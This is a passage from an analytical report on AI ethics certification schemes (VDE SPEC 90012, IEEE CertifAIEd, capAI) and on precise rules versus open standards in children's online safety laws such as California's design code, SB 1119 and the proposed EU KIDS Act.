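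Because the calculation rounds twice, a one-step disagreement on one of the twelve indicators can lower the tool's transparency from a C to a D. Suppose the company gives employers only a shortened version of the documentation. One assessor counts this as access and awards the C in the table, while another awards a D. For the second assessor, accessibility averages 3.5, which rounds to 4, and the value score becomes 2.5, which rounds to 3, a D.

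Other disagreements do not change the final letter because of rounding. If the second assessor had instead given the characteristics of the data a B, the data sets criterion would have improved to a B, but transparency would still have been a C. Measuring agreement only on the final letters would miss such differences, so a test of the standard should also compare the indicator ratings.

The rounding rule is ambiguous. Hauschke and Hildebrandt call for a "rounded average" but also for rounding "to the next integer". Their written example rounds 0.5 to 1, which fits both ordinary rounding and always rounding up. The calculation above uses ordinary rounding, as the word "average" suggests. An assessor who always rounded up would give accessibility an E and the tool a D.

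### What an average can hide

Averages allow good results to make up for bad ones. The privacy value has three criteria, and the first has only one indicator, compliance with the GDPR. An organisation that breaks that law but gets an A for the other two criteria has a privacy score of (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, so it could in principle display a C for privacy. A negative anchor would not prevent this, because anchors work only within a criterion and have no equivalent at the level of the value.

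In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group advised against averaging scores across indicators. It compared averages to school marks, where a B in one test offsets a D in another. It preferred the method used to rate water quality, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. The group considered each indicator necessary, so none could substitute for another. Checking a system for biases, for example, achieves nothing if the developer then leaves them in place. The group therefore wanted a list of minimum requirements for each grade. It admitted that this would give developers little reason to improve an indicator beyond the minimum, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade of those who did.

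The 2022 standard uses averages and gives no reason for the change. It keeps a minimum rule only for products that contain several models or data sets. The worst of these determines the grade for an indicator, so one badly documented data set lowers the grade however good the others are. Higher grades on other indicators can still offset that low grade.

Weighting criteria equally is also a choice. Hauschke and Hildebrandt give all criteria under a value "the same significance". Fairness has three criteria, which are fairness during development (seven indicators), working and supply chain conditions (two) and ecological development (three). Before rounding, each indicator for fairness during development therefore counts for 1/21 of the fairness grade, and each indicator for ecological development counts for 1/9. As a result, the use of renewable energy in data centres counts more than twice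 as much as having metrics that track whether the system treats groups fairly, which few buyers of hiring software would expect from a letter grade for fairness.

The tables label only one indicator as an anchor, a positive one on the anonymity of the data used. If the developer can justify that the data set contains no personal data, the criterion for protecting personal data gets an A. This makes sense for a system that predicts when machines will break, but is riskier for a chatbot that people confide in. If the assessor takes "the used data" to mean the training data, the chatbot could get an A for this criterion even if nothing protects what its users tell it from attacks.

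### When one failure should sink the grade

If the explanations for applicants were a negative anchor, the hiring tool would get a G for intelligibility. Its value score for transparency would then be (2 + 1 + 6 + 3) / 4, or 3, and its grade would fall from a C to a D. *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), by Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, extends the model and focuses on whether one such failure should count for more.

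The VPCIO model adds a level of principles between values and criteria. It defines a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action. It has three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and moves transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability down to the level of principles. Principles give developers more definite instructions than values do, but the extra level adds another stage at which high and low scores can offset each other.

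Martin and colleagues' main example is a robot that searches for radiological hazards. In a fictional assessment, the robot gets a D for its protection against attacks, because the developer has only partly defined the security measures. Under the 2022 standard, a negative anchor fails only at a G. They argue that a D may already be unacceptable in a robot that lives depend on, so they treat the anchor as failed and give the whole criterion a D. They then show that the same facts and indicator grades give the robot a B for well-being if the other scores can offset the failure at higher levels, but a D if the failure carries upward.

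In a second fictional case, the robot detects 95% of white people and others but only 50% of people of colour. Martin and colleagues think this failure should carry all the way up to the value of justice, because a person's life can depend on being detected. They are less sure about an app that swaps faces in photographs for fun and produces worse results when the two faces differ in skin colour. They suggest that other scores might reasonably offset this failure, as long as the low score for non-discrimination remains visible.

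These verdicts are plausible, and a fixed average could not produce both. But setting the anchors and minimum grades separately for each use makes grades harder to compare, because two products with a B for well-being may have met different requirements. Martin and colleagues expect another body to define the anchors, which would at least keep that decision away from the developer.

### IEEE CertifAIEd

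The CertifAIEd scheme starts with the organisation around an AI system. For each value, IEEE lists "drivers", which help an organisation to achieve it, and "inhibitors", which get in the way. The accountability specification has five drivers and three inhibitors:

| Drivers of accountability | Inhibitors of accountability |
|---|---|
| Capable and mature governance | Random and systematic errors |
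| Clear and consistent operation of the system | Rubber stamping |
| Human oversight | Inadequate or missing records |
| Users who know about the AI and can challenge it | |
| Upkeep of an ethical profile | |

Volunteers from law, computing, safety, auditing and other fields drew up this list in 16 workshops. They included inhibitors because staffing, management and technical limits can frustrate good intentions. The criteria have two levels, and the public specification includes only Level 1, the more general one.

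Each driver or inhibitor leads to requirements, some mandatory and others recommended. The specification assigns these to the developer, the integrator who assembles the system, the operator, the maintainer or the regulator, but gives end users no duties.

An assessment begins with an ethical risk profile, which determines how many requirements apply. Low-impact products face the fewest requirements, and medium-impact products face more. A product must meet every requirement if it is likely to harm anyone's well-being, health, safety, security, privacy or welfare. Read literally, that could include almost any chatbot that handles personal conversations, so whether such a chatbot must meet them all depends largely on how strictly whoever draws up the profile interprets "likelihood". The public annex marks all eight of its entries as high-impact and does not show which a low-impact product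 could ignore.

The applicant then submits evidence. For human oversight, this includes tools that explain the system, a protocol for human intervention, managers' written approval of the intended use, and a chart of who is responsible at each stage. The applicant must also show "reasonable and proportionate human review". A chip in a fire alarm needs review only at the design and manufacturing stage, whereas a healthcare robot or a system that makes hiring decisions needs it throughout its life.

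The assessor checks for critical findings and gives an overall score from 1 to 5. The usual passing score is 3, though a riskier element may need a higher one, and IEEE allows a different scale for any requirement. The assessor sets out the results in a document called the Case for Ethics, and a separate certifier decides whether to award the certification mark, so the person who worked with the client does not make the final decision. But if the certifier relies on the assessor's file, the certifier's approval is not an independent assessment and should not count as evidence that two assessors agree.

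IEEE gives assessors much more guidance on where to look than on what is good enough. An organisation must have a "suitable and sufficient" governance framework and "adequate" records. A score of 3 means it "meets baseline requirements" and a 4 means it "sustains" them, but IEEE doesn't describe the evidence that separates the two. Two assessors could read the same error log and disagree about whether it is adequate, much as the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a reply set good boundaries. The VDE standard is stronger here because it ties most grades to a finding. But IEEE's looser wording lets an assessor treat the fire alarm and the robot differently without new tables.

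IEEE warns that the certificate becomes less effective during its period of validity unless the criteria keep up with changes in technology, law and expectations.

### capAI

capAI is a procedure that Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues at the universities of Oxford and Bologna published in 2022 to help organisations prepare for the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. It has three parts. An internal review protocol takes the organisation through the design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement of a system. A summary datasheet supplies information for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. An optional external scorecard tells customers and others about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

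The procedure is closer to a quality-control manual than to an energy label. For example, it helps an organisation notice that nobody has planned for the system's retirement, which a single inspection before launch might miss. But each organisation defines its own values, so two scorecards can describe equally careful processes with different aims.

### Who makes the remaining judgements

Each scheme spares the assessor some value judgements, which other people then have to make.

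| Scheme | What the assessor no longer decides | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Which facts matter, what grade each earns and how to combine them | The drafters choose criteria and weights; buyers or regulators choose an acceptable grade |
| VPCIO | The same | Whoever adapts the model to a use chooses the anchors, the minimum grades and how far a failure carries |
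| IEEE CertifAIEd | Which topics and kinds of evidence to examine | The risk profile determines the requirements; the assessor decides what is "adequate" or "proportionate" |
| capAI | Which stages to review and what to record | The organisation chooses the values it will follow |

Under the VDE standard, for example, a developer gets an A for its definition of fairness, whichever definition it chose, if it wrote the definition together with the affected and marginalised groups, follows it throughout the system's life, checks that it does so, and publishes a justification. In the example with 200 applicants, the makers of both the perfect selector and the equal-numbers selector could earn that A. The two assessors who disagreed about those selectors would now give the same grade, because neither has to decide what fairness means. The standard leaves the two-step justification that Buijsman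 and Veluwenkamp recommend to the developer, and the assessor checks that a justification exists without judging whether it is good.

The 2020 proposal had been more demanding. For bias in the training data, its top grade required that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". These include equal selection rates and equal error rates, the two measures that conflicted in the example with 200 applicants, so an honest developer could seldom have earned that grade. The standard avoids this problem by grading the process, but it leaves the outcome ungraded. None of its fairness indicators limits how differently a system may treat two groups, and the only percentages in its grading tables concern renewable energy.

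The choice of drafters matters too. Hallensleben's slides describe standardisation as building consensus among all relevant stakeholders, and the AI Ethics Impact Group wanted to negotiate the grades with everyone involved. But a VDE SPEC does not require all potential stakeholders to take part. This one's project group came largely from companies such as Bosch, BASF, Siemens and SAP, along with universities, the certifier TÜV Süd and the think tank iRights.Lab. Their choices may be sensible, but a jobseekers' organisation might have weighted fairness differently.

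Finally, assessors need a separate way to decide which grades are good enough for each use. Under the AI Ethics Impact Group's scheme, a system that predicts reoffending would carry the same label whether it was used in parole hearings or to plan support for released prisoners. The group proposed setting the required grades with a risk matrix, based on how much harm the system could do and how far the people affected depend on its decision. The matrix sorts uses into five classes, from class 0, which needs no ethical assessment, to class 4, where nobody should use an algorithmic system. The same recommendation algorithm could be harmless when it selects clothing advertisements but dangerous when it controls access to medicines. The group left the boundaries between classes to be negotiated later, so the matrix does not settle borderline cases.

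### Principles and system parts that lack measures

Drafters who want to grade outcomes need measures to build on. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures that computing researchers have proposed. It found 257 papers, published up to August 2023, that offered at least one measure for the eleven principles in Jobin and colleagues' survey of guidelines. The papers contained 791 measures.

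About 90% of the measures concern four principles: fairness (367), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven principles (freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility) share 79 measures. A few measures count towards more than one principle. This distribution differs from the emphasis in the guidelines, where non-maleficence and responsibility each appeared in more than twice as many documents as trust did. Researchers have probably concentrated on what they can calculate from data they already have, such as differences in error rates between groups.

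The measures also assess some parts of a system more often than others. About 57% assess the model and 43% its output, while 25% assess how users interact with the output and 16% the data. Very few cover a whole system, and most of those estimate its energy use or emissions. This matters because harm can arise from how parts interact, even when each works as intended. For example, users may rely too much on an accurate model with a clear interface.

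Only 213 measures (27%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where the threshold should lie. Many of the criteria concern fairness and require parity between groups, which developers can rarely achieve exactly, so they often use a rule of thumb, such as the American guideline that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. For transparency, researchers proposed criteria such as that a good explanation should be "sparse" or "stable", without specifying how sparse or stable. An assessor who uses one of these measures still has to decide whether the resulting number is acceptable.

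Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring, although some harms build up slowly. For example, a companion chatbot could pass every test at launch and still make some teenagers lonelier over a year.

The review's search ended before most current research on language models was published, and it excluded robots and work outside computing. Responsibility may be easier to assess through documents and interviews than through formulas, so a shortage of numerical measures does not prove that it can't be assessed. The reviewers had to interpret each measure to decide which harm it related to. Two of them independently coded the first 100 measures before agreeing on an approach, but the lead author then coded most of the rest, and the paper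 reports no agreement statistic.

### Passing the checklist without serving the value

A company can satisfy a checklist without making the people it affects any better off. The AI Ethics Impact Group, which designed one of these schemes, warned that checking only processes "may invite 'fig leaf behaviour'", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Checking only processes would also leave ethically sensitive decisions to internal committees and depend on good intentions.

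The group responded by combining requirements for the process with requirements for the system itself, which outsiders can verify and compare more easily. This works when the system requirements are close to what people experience, but the VDE indicator on interfaces shows how hard that is. Its wording is about whether the interface "adequately informs" users, but the grade depends mainly on whether the developer used their feedback. A developer could get an A for consulting every group even if the interface still confuses them, while a developer who writes a clear interface without consulting anyone gets a C. The indicator has some value because consultation usually helps, but an assessor who wants to know whether users understand the system would learn more by asking some of them.

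IEEE treats box-ticking as a failing in its own right. Under the inhibitor "rubber stamping", which means following the letter of a requirement but not its spirit, an organisation must show that it can implement and measure its ethics policy and that its board regularly considers ethics. The evidence includes board minutes, annual reports, a register of ethical issues and a named person in charge. A company with a good compliance department could produce all of these without changing its product. Questionnaires from business partners are harder to stage, as are the interviews with employees and clients that IEEE lists under another heading. Records of the number of incidents and the speed of emergency responses are also harder to stage, because they describe what happened rather than what the company planned.

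Averaging gives companies another way to improve a grade without fixing the worst problem. The maker of the hiring tool could complete its documentation, including the missing search for proxies, and publish it with the names of the data attributes the tool uses. Both documentation criteria would then get an A and accessibility a C. The value score would fall to (0 + 0 + 3 + 2) / 4, or 1.25, which would give the tool a B for transparency. The better grade would reflect a real improvement, because researchers and journalists would benefit from the publication. But an applicant who wanted to know why the tool had rejected her would still have no usable explanation.

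Neither the VDE standard nor the IEEE specification reports how often independent assessors reach the same grade, or whether products with better grades lead to better treatment of people. To study both questions, two teams could separately grade the same twenty hiring tools, and researchers could ask rejected applicants what they understood about the decision. If tools with an A for transparency left applicants as confused as tools with a D, agreement between the teams would not be enough to show that applicants understand decisions better when a tool has a better grade.

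## Can precise rules replace open standards?

The VDE standard leaves assessors less to decide than the IEEE scheme does, and lawmakers who want to protect children online must also choose how much to leave to judgement. They can write an open standard, which uses general evaluative words that people apply case by case, or a precise rule, whose conditions anyone can check with little judgement. For example, "drive safely" is a standard, and "drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule. California's 2022 design code for children relied on open standards, and in March 2026 a federal appeals court kept several of them suspended because companies could not tell what they prohibited.

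### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. Drafters decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Writing a rule takes more work, because the drafters have to research situations that may never arise. A standard is harder to apply, because companies need advice to predict the verdict and each assessor has to work out the answer.

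The cheaper choice therefore depends largely on how often people will apply the law. If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard, and saves *s* each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper once:

number of applications > *W* / *s*

Suppose a regulator spends an extra $300,000 on research and hearings to define an addictive feed, and the definition saves $2,000 on each assessment. The rule recovers its extra cost after 150 assessments. Such a rule would be worthwhile for a feature that thousands of apps share, but not for one found in only five experimental toys.

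Wrong verdicts also do harm. A speed limit catches a driver who is doing 55 safely on an empty road and misses one who is doing 45 in thick fog. Kaplow thought people who make this complaint often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. A drafter could set separate limits for fog and empty roads, and a hurried official could apply "drive safely" crudely. But every added clause costs money to write and gives assessors more to misread, and the open texture of language means that no drafter can foresee every case.

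### California's design code

California's legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. In 2023 it won a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case continues. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned most of that order but kept the suspension of a duty to assess and reduce risks to children. The trial judge then suspended the whole Act again. California appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled on the appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026.

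The dispute about wording concerned five provisions. Four restrict how businesses use children's data, and the fifth restricts "dark patterns", which the Act defines as interfaces that substantially undermine a user's autonomy or choices.

| Provision | What a business may not do | Disputed words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | Use a child's data in ways that it knows, or has reason to know, are materially detrimental to a child's health or well-being | "Materially detrimental", "well-being" |
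| Profiling | Profile children by default, unless it has appropriate safeguards and either the service requires profiling or there is a compelling reason | "Best interests of children", as the test of a compelling reason |
| Unnecessary data | Collect, sell, share or keep data that the service does not need, without a compelling reason | The same |
| New purposes | Use a child's data for a purpose other than the original one, without a compelling reason | The same |
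| Dark patterns | Use them to make children give up unnecessary data or privacy, or do something materially detrimental to themselves | "Materially detrimental", "well-being" |

Companies had good reason to want predictable verdicts. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent design affecting 100,000 children could cost its maker $250 million.

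### Why the judges found the wording too vague

Under the US Constitution, a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Judges apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech.

California argued that the disputed words have a plain meaning. It said a use of data is materially detrimental if it causes meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state, or to their overall health and happiness. Its examples included using a child's data to connect the child with a sexual abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling.

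The judges considered these extreme examples, which did not settle harder cases such as sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. Suppose a football app uses a child's favourite team to choose which final score to send at 11 p.m., and the child stays up to watch the highlights. The app's maker cannot tell from the State's definition whether an hour of lost sleep is "meaningful" harm. Hart would have expected some debatable cases under any general wording, but the judges thought the range here was "vast".

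The wording also referred to "a child". NetChoice argued that a regulator would therefore have to judge a practice by its effect on any single child, and the judges found this persuasive. A company with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm the regulator considered material. A feature that upset only one child in 100,000 would still upset about ten on a service with a million young users.

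California pointed to its family courts, which use the phrase "best interests" in decisions about custody, guardianship and young offenders. The judges accepted that the phrase is clear enough in those courts, but only because each case depends on the facts about a particular child. California's Supreme Court has said that bright-line rules are inappropriate in this area. The design code instead required a business to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service.

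The State's remaining defence was that a business is liable for detrimental practices only if it knows, or has reason to know, of the harm. Such a condition can keep a vague law from being struck down. For contrast, the judges cited a federal offence that requires reasonable cause to believe that pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, will be made into illegal drugs. A seller can apply that test to the facts they know. But a company that knows its app makes some children lose half an hour of sleep still does not know whether that loss is "material".

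The definition of dark patterns did not help either. It identifies a kind of interface, but the judges observed that a business cannot tell from it which of the resulting harms count.

Some of these faults would be easier to repair than others. Lawmakers could replace "a child" with a stated share of young users. "Best interests" is harder to repair, because family courts apply it using facts that designers do not have.

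### What the ruling left undecided

The judges ruled only on the preliminary injunction. They held that NetChoice was likely to succeed in arguing that the five provisions are too vague, and they kept those provisions suspended. They did not finally decide the vagueness question, and the case went back to the district court (Johnson, 2026, *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*).

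The judges also sent back two other disputes, about free speech rather than vagueness. One was over which businesses the Act covers. The Act's definition lists six indicators, including evidence that many children routinely use a service and design elements that appeal to children, such as cartoons. NetChoice argued that the definition regulates speech according to its content. The judges read any one indicator as sufficient, and noted that businesses can check some of them from audience data without examining any content. NetChoice had challenged the definition in all its applications, but had not shown how it would affect the full range of services, which might include ride-hailing and payment apps. The judges therefore lifted the injunction that rested on NetChoice's argument about content.

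The other concerned the duty to estimate children's ages "with a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of the business's data practices. A business can avoid this duty by giving every user the protections meant for children. The judges could not tell from the evidence whether the duty restricted speech, so they lifted that part of the injunction too and asked the district court to reconsider the question.

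Open wording is not always unlawful. The age-estimation duty uses words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", but the trial judge had rejected NetChoice's claim that it was too vague. Such wording may be less of a problem in this duty because a company that cannot tell what "reasonable" requires can protect all users instead of estimating their ages. The harmful-use provision has no such alternative.

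### Removing the vague words

On the day of the ruling, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group that filed briefs in the case, published *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). EPIC argued that California could remove the vague words and keep the substantive limits on collecting and using data and the ban on manipulation. "Best interests" would be especially easy to remove because it appears only in exceptions.

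EPIC is right about where the phrase appears, but removing an exception makes a law stricter. Suppose a video app profiles children by default so that it can offer help to those who are watching a lot of self-harm material. The amended law would forbid this profiling, however much good it did, if the service could run without it.

Removing "materially detrimental" would have a larger effect. The dark patterns provision would still protect data and privacy, but the harmful-use provision would no longer prohibit anything. The amended law would be easier to apply, but it would lose its general ban on using data to harm children, the provision closest to the principle behind the Act.

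Johnson, who advises the children's media charity Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California, recommends that lawmakers define such terms or avoid them, and that they regulate design features. She notes that the United Nations has explained what "best interests" means in the digital world, but the United States has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so those explanations do not settle the phrase's meaning in American law. Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina have adopted more precise wording.

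EPIC (2026) published a model law along these lines in February. On 3 December, EPIC and the campaign group Design It For Us released a new edition. It requires companies to turn off harmful data practices and design features, including addictive feeds, by default for all users. A company has to check a user's age only if it offers such a feature and the user asks for it.

The February edition lists the features in detail. They include:

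- feeds that use personal data beyond the preferences that the user has expressed and a few other permitted inputs
- videos that play automatically, except the next one in a series the user has chosen
- feeds that keep loading without a request
- rewards that arrive unpredictably
- push notifications between midnight and 6 a.m.

An assessor could check most of these with a new account and a clock. But EPIC also included any feature "intended to induce compulsive use", as well as a power for the state's attorney general to ban further features. A separate section requires larger companies to assess whether each new feature could cause compulsive use by minors. If a safer alternative exists, they must make it the default, unless it would reduce the product's benefit to minors by substantially more than the risk.

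EPIC's definition of compulsive use is narrower than "materially detrimental". The user must find it hard to stop or cut down despite wanting to, and the use must materially disrupt a major activity such as sleeping, eating or learning. An hour of lost sleep would therefore not count if the child was happy to stay up, and hurt feelings alone would never count. EPIC had studied the California litigation closely, but it still kept an open standard alongside its rules. Assessors would have to decide how much disruption is "material" and when a benefit outweighs a risk.

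Some states have enacted a similar mixture. New Jersey's design code, signed on 11 August 2026 and effective in September 2027, relies on protective defaults and limits on particular features, but also broadly prohibits dark patterns, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *A New Design Code Takes Root in the Garden State*.

Specific wording takes time to prepare. Vermont's design code dates from 2025, but in October 2026 EPIC was still commenting on two proposed rules for implementing it. Specific wording also doesn't end litigation, because a law that is precise enough to overcome a vagueness objection may still be challenged on free speech grounds. EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* reports that on 24 November 2026 NetChoice challenged Vermont's code and a New York law that limits addictive feeds and night-time notifications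 for minors. EPIC expects both challenges to fail, but it helped Vermont's lawmakers write the code, so it is not a neutral source.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Its text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) combines rules and standards on almost every subject.

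| Subject | Wording that an assessor can check fairly directly | Wording that needs more judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | By default, at most one hour per session and two hours a day | Protective features "reasonably related" to the risks |
| Memory of past conversations | Off by default | If on by default for users aged 16 or 17, "effective guardrails" |
| Returning to the app | Push notifications off by default | No suggestion that the child "needs to return frequently" |
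| The chatbot's claims and tone | No claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | No "excessive praise or flattery" |
| Psychological harm | None | Harm must be "severe and reasonably foreseeable" for a "reasonable child" |

Most of the defaults would settle questions about the companion chatbot on which Ruth and Owen disagreed. Memory was on for everyone, so the design would fail for users aged 13 to 15. The sign-up screen let children turn on notifications themselves, but under SB 1119 only a parent may do that. Ruth and Owen would not need to decide whether memory is essential to a companion, or how to weigh the children it comforted against the children it made feel guilty. They could still disagree about guardrails for older users. If a parent allowed notifications, they would also have to decide whether "I missed you" is a claim to feel emotion. It seems to be one, though Owen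 might call it a figure of speech.

The "reasonable child" standard partly addresses the Ninth Circuit's concern about liability for harm to any single child, because assessors need not judge a chatbot by its most sensitive user. But the law defines a child as anyone under 18, and a reasonable 7-year-old differs greatly from a reasonable 17-year-old. Companies could also object that "excessive" praise is as unclear as "material" detriment. Penalties are higher than under the design code, at up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Larger operators must also commission independent audits, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market, so auditors will also have to interpret terms such as "excessive".

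The year before, California's lawmakers had tried a different approach. Their bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025). Newsom vetoed it and, in a message that the Legislature reproduces, asked for protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". His concern was reasonable. A chatbot that can discuss self-harm might foreseeably encourage it in some conversation, so a strict reading of the bill would have kept children from using many chatbots that were usually safe.

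SB 1119 then drew the opposite of NetChoice's complaint about the design code. According to a California Assembly analysis, trade associations led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended its "overly prescriptive and burdensome" duties. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticises chatbot bills both for "nebulous definitions" of harm and for fixed time limits. Ambrose prefers parental controls because families differ.

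SB 1119 allows some flexibility, since parents can change all of the defaults. But nobody can change them without a linked parent's account, so a 17-year-old without one who practises Spanish with a companion chatbot would have to stop after two hours, even if the practice was only helping them.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

In its Digital Services Act, the European Union began with an open standard and added detail later. Article 28 requires online platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the European Commission followed this with more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025. Leaving the statute's wording open postponed much of the drafting work but did not avoid it.

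On 17 September 2026 the Commission presented a separate regulation, the KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy" (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that children could open their own accounts on the services the act covers from age 15. From 13, a parent could open a restricted account for them, with at most one hour of use a day. The proposal would also ban addictive features and profiling-based recommendations on minors' accounts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that AI chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

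The age and time limits are precise rules, but "addictive" is an evaluative word, so how far assessors agree will depend on how precisely the final text and any guidelines define it. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that the KIDS Act and another recent proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

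Setting any precise limit involves a value judgement. California's default limit for companion chatbots is two hours a day, while the EU proposal would allow one hour on a restricted account, although the two limits apply to different sets of services.

The KIDS Act is not yet law. The European Commission was still collecting comments on it in autumn 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*), and the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before anyone has to comply.

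### Redrafting one criterion

Suppose a certifier wants to replace the criterion "the service is not detrimental to children's wellbeing" with "the service has no addictive feed by default". The certifier defines an addictive feed as a stream of posts, videos or other media that the service selects or ranks using data about the child's past behaviour, unless the child has asked for that kind of material. This rule is close to the restriction in EPIC's February edition.

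An assessor can test a service against the new criterion by opening two accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds. She watches only football videos to the end on one account and only cooking videos to the end on the other. She doesn't follow anyone or choose a topic on either. If one feed fills with football and the other with cooking, the service fails. She does not have to decide whether the videos are bad for anyone. The table compares the likely verdicts on four designs.

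| Design | "Not detrimental to wellbeing" | "No addictive feed by default" |
|---|---|---|
| Endless video feed, ranked by what the child has watched | Probably fails | Fails |
| Chatbot that pleads with lonely children not to leave | Probably fails, though assessors may differ | Passes |
| Reading app that lists ten stories a day, at a level inferred from earlier answers | Passes | Fails |
| Library of audiobooks in alphabetical order | Passes | Passes |

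The new criterion does not cover the pleading chatbot, because the chatbot writes its replies instead of selecting them from a collection as a feed does. This is true even if the replies count as a "stream of media". A separate rule could cover the pleading, but the certifier would have to think of it first. SB 1119 has such a rule, which requires reasonable measures against chatbots that discourage children from taking breaks.

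The reading app, by contrast, fails the rule because it ranks stories using the child's past answers, even though it stops after ten stories and helps children find books they can read. Its maker could comply by asking children to choose their own level, but some would choose badly.

The certifier might try a narrower definition. The *Children's Social Media Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines an addictive feed in terms of media that users have generated or shared. Under that definition, the reading app would pass because its stories come from publishers. But so would an endless feed of professionally made cartoons, which might keep a child awake just as long.

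Whether the redrafted criterion is better overall depends on how well assessors apply the original one. Suppose that 20 of 100 services are detrimental, and that everyone would agree on which ones if they had unlimited time and evidence. The new criterion misses 4 of the 20 and wrongly includes 6 of the 80 harmless services, making 10 mistakes, and assessors almost always agree on the result. If each assessor independently misjudged 15 services in 100 under the original criterion, two assessors would agree only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and each would make more mistakes than the new criterion does. If they misjudged only 5 in 100, they would agree 90.5% of the time, still less often than under the new criterion, but each would make fewer mistakes than it does.

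This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but the rule's mistakes are easier to exploit. A company can read the definition, turn off its feed and put its effort into a chatbot that keeps children talking, confident that every assessor will pass it. Under the open criterion, it could not be sure of passing. The certifier could limit this problem by using the feed test first and then applying the open criterion to services that pass. It could also let makers of products such as the reading app apply for an exemption. Assessors would not need to use judgement on the obvious failures, but Ruth and Owen would still have to decide about the chatbot.

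## Which changes to rubrics and procedures make assessors more consistent?

When a certifier keeps an open criterion because no precise rule fits, it can still try to make assessments more consistent by rewriting the rubric, training the assessors, or combining several people's scores. Each method addresses a different source of disagreement. Researchers have tried some of these methods on ethical criteria, but the evidence for the rest comes from other kinds of assessment.

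| Method | Disagreement it addresses | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored scores with examples | What a word means, or where a threshold lies | **Ethical criteria:** transparency of AI companies |
| Double scoring and adjudication | Slips and overlooked evidence | **Ethical criteria:** transparency of AI companies |
| Training on shared cases | Misread instructions, uneven strictness | **Ethical criteria:** chatbot replies on mental health, but with no untrained group for comparison |
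| Averaging | Random error | **Ethical criteria:** chatbot replies on mental health |
| List of admissible evidence | What counts as proof | **Borrowed:** software security |
| Fewer score levels | Close calls between neighbouring scores | **Borrowed:** studies of conversation and of simulated witnesses |
| Binding precedents | Cases that the wording leaves open | **Borrowed:** moderation of online comments |
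| Noise audit | None directly, because it only measures disagreement | **Borrowed:** insurance and criminal sentencing |
| Delphi rounds | Misunderstandings and unshared reasons | **Borrowed:** expert forecasts of AI risks |

### Anchors and examples

Stouten (2019), in *Exploring How Developers Could Include the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines*, studied a checklist that had no anchors. She asked three developers who had worked on the same AI demonstration to answer 65 draft questions from the EU's expert group on AI. They contradicted each other on 25 of them. When asked who was responsible for governing the data, for example, they gave answers ranging from the developers to the whole company.

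The developers contradicted each other on 62% of the open-ended questions (18 of 29), but on only 19% of the closed ones (7 of 36), which could be answered with a yes, a no or a name. They left a larger share of the closed questions incomplete, but the gap remained among questions that all three answered fully, at 78% for open-ended questions and 28% for closed ones. However, the two kinds of question covered different topics, and three people is a very small sample.

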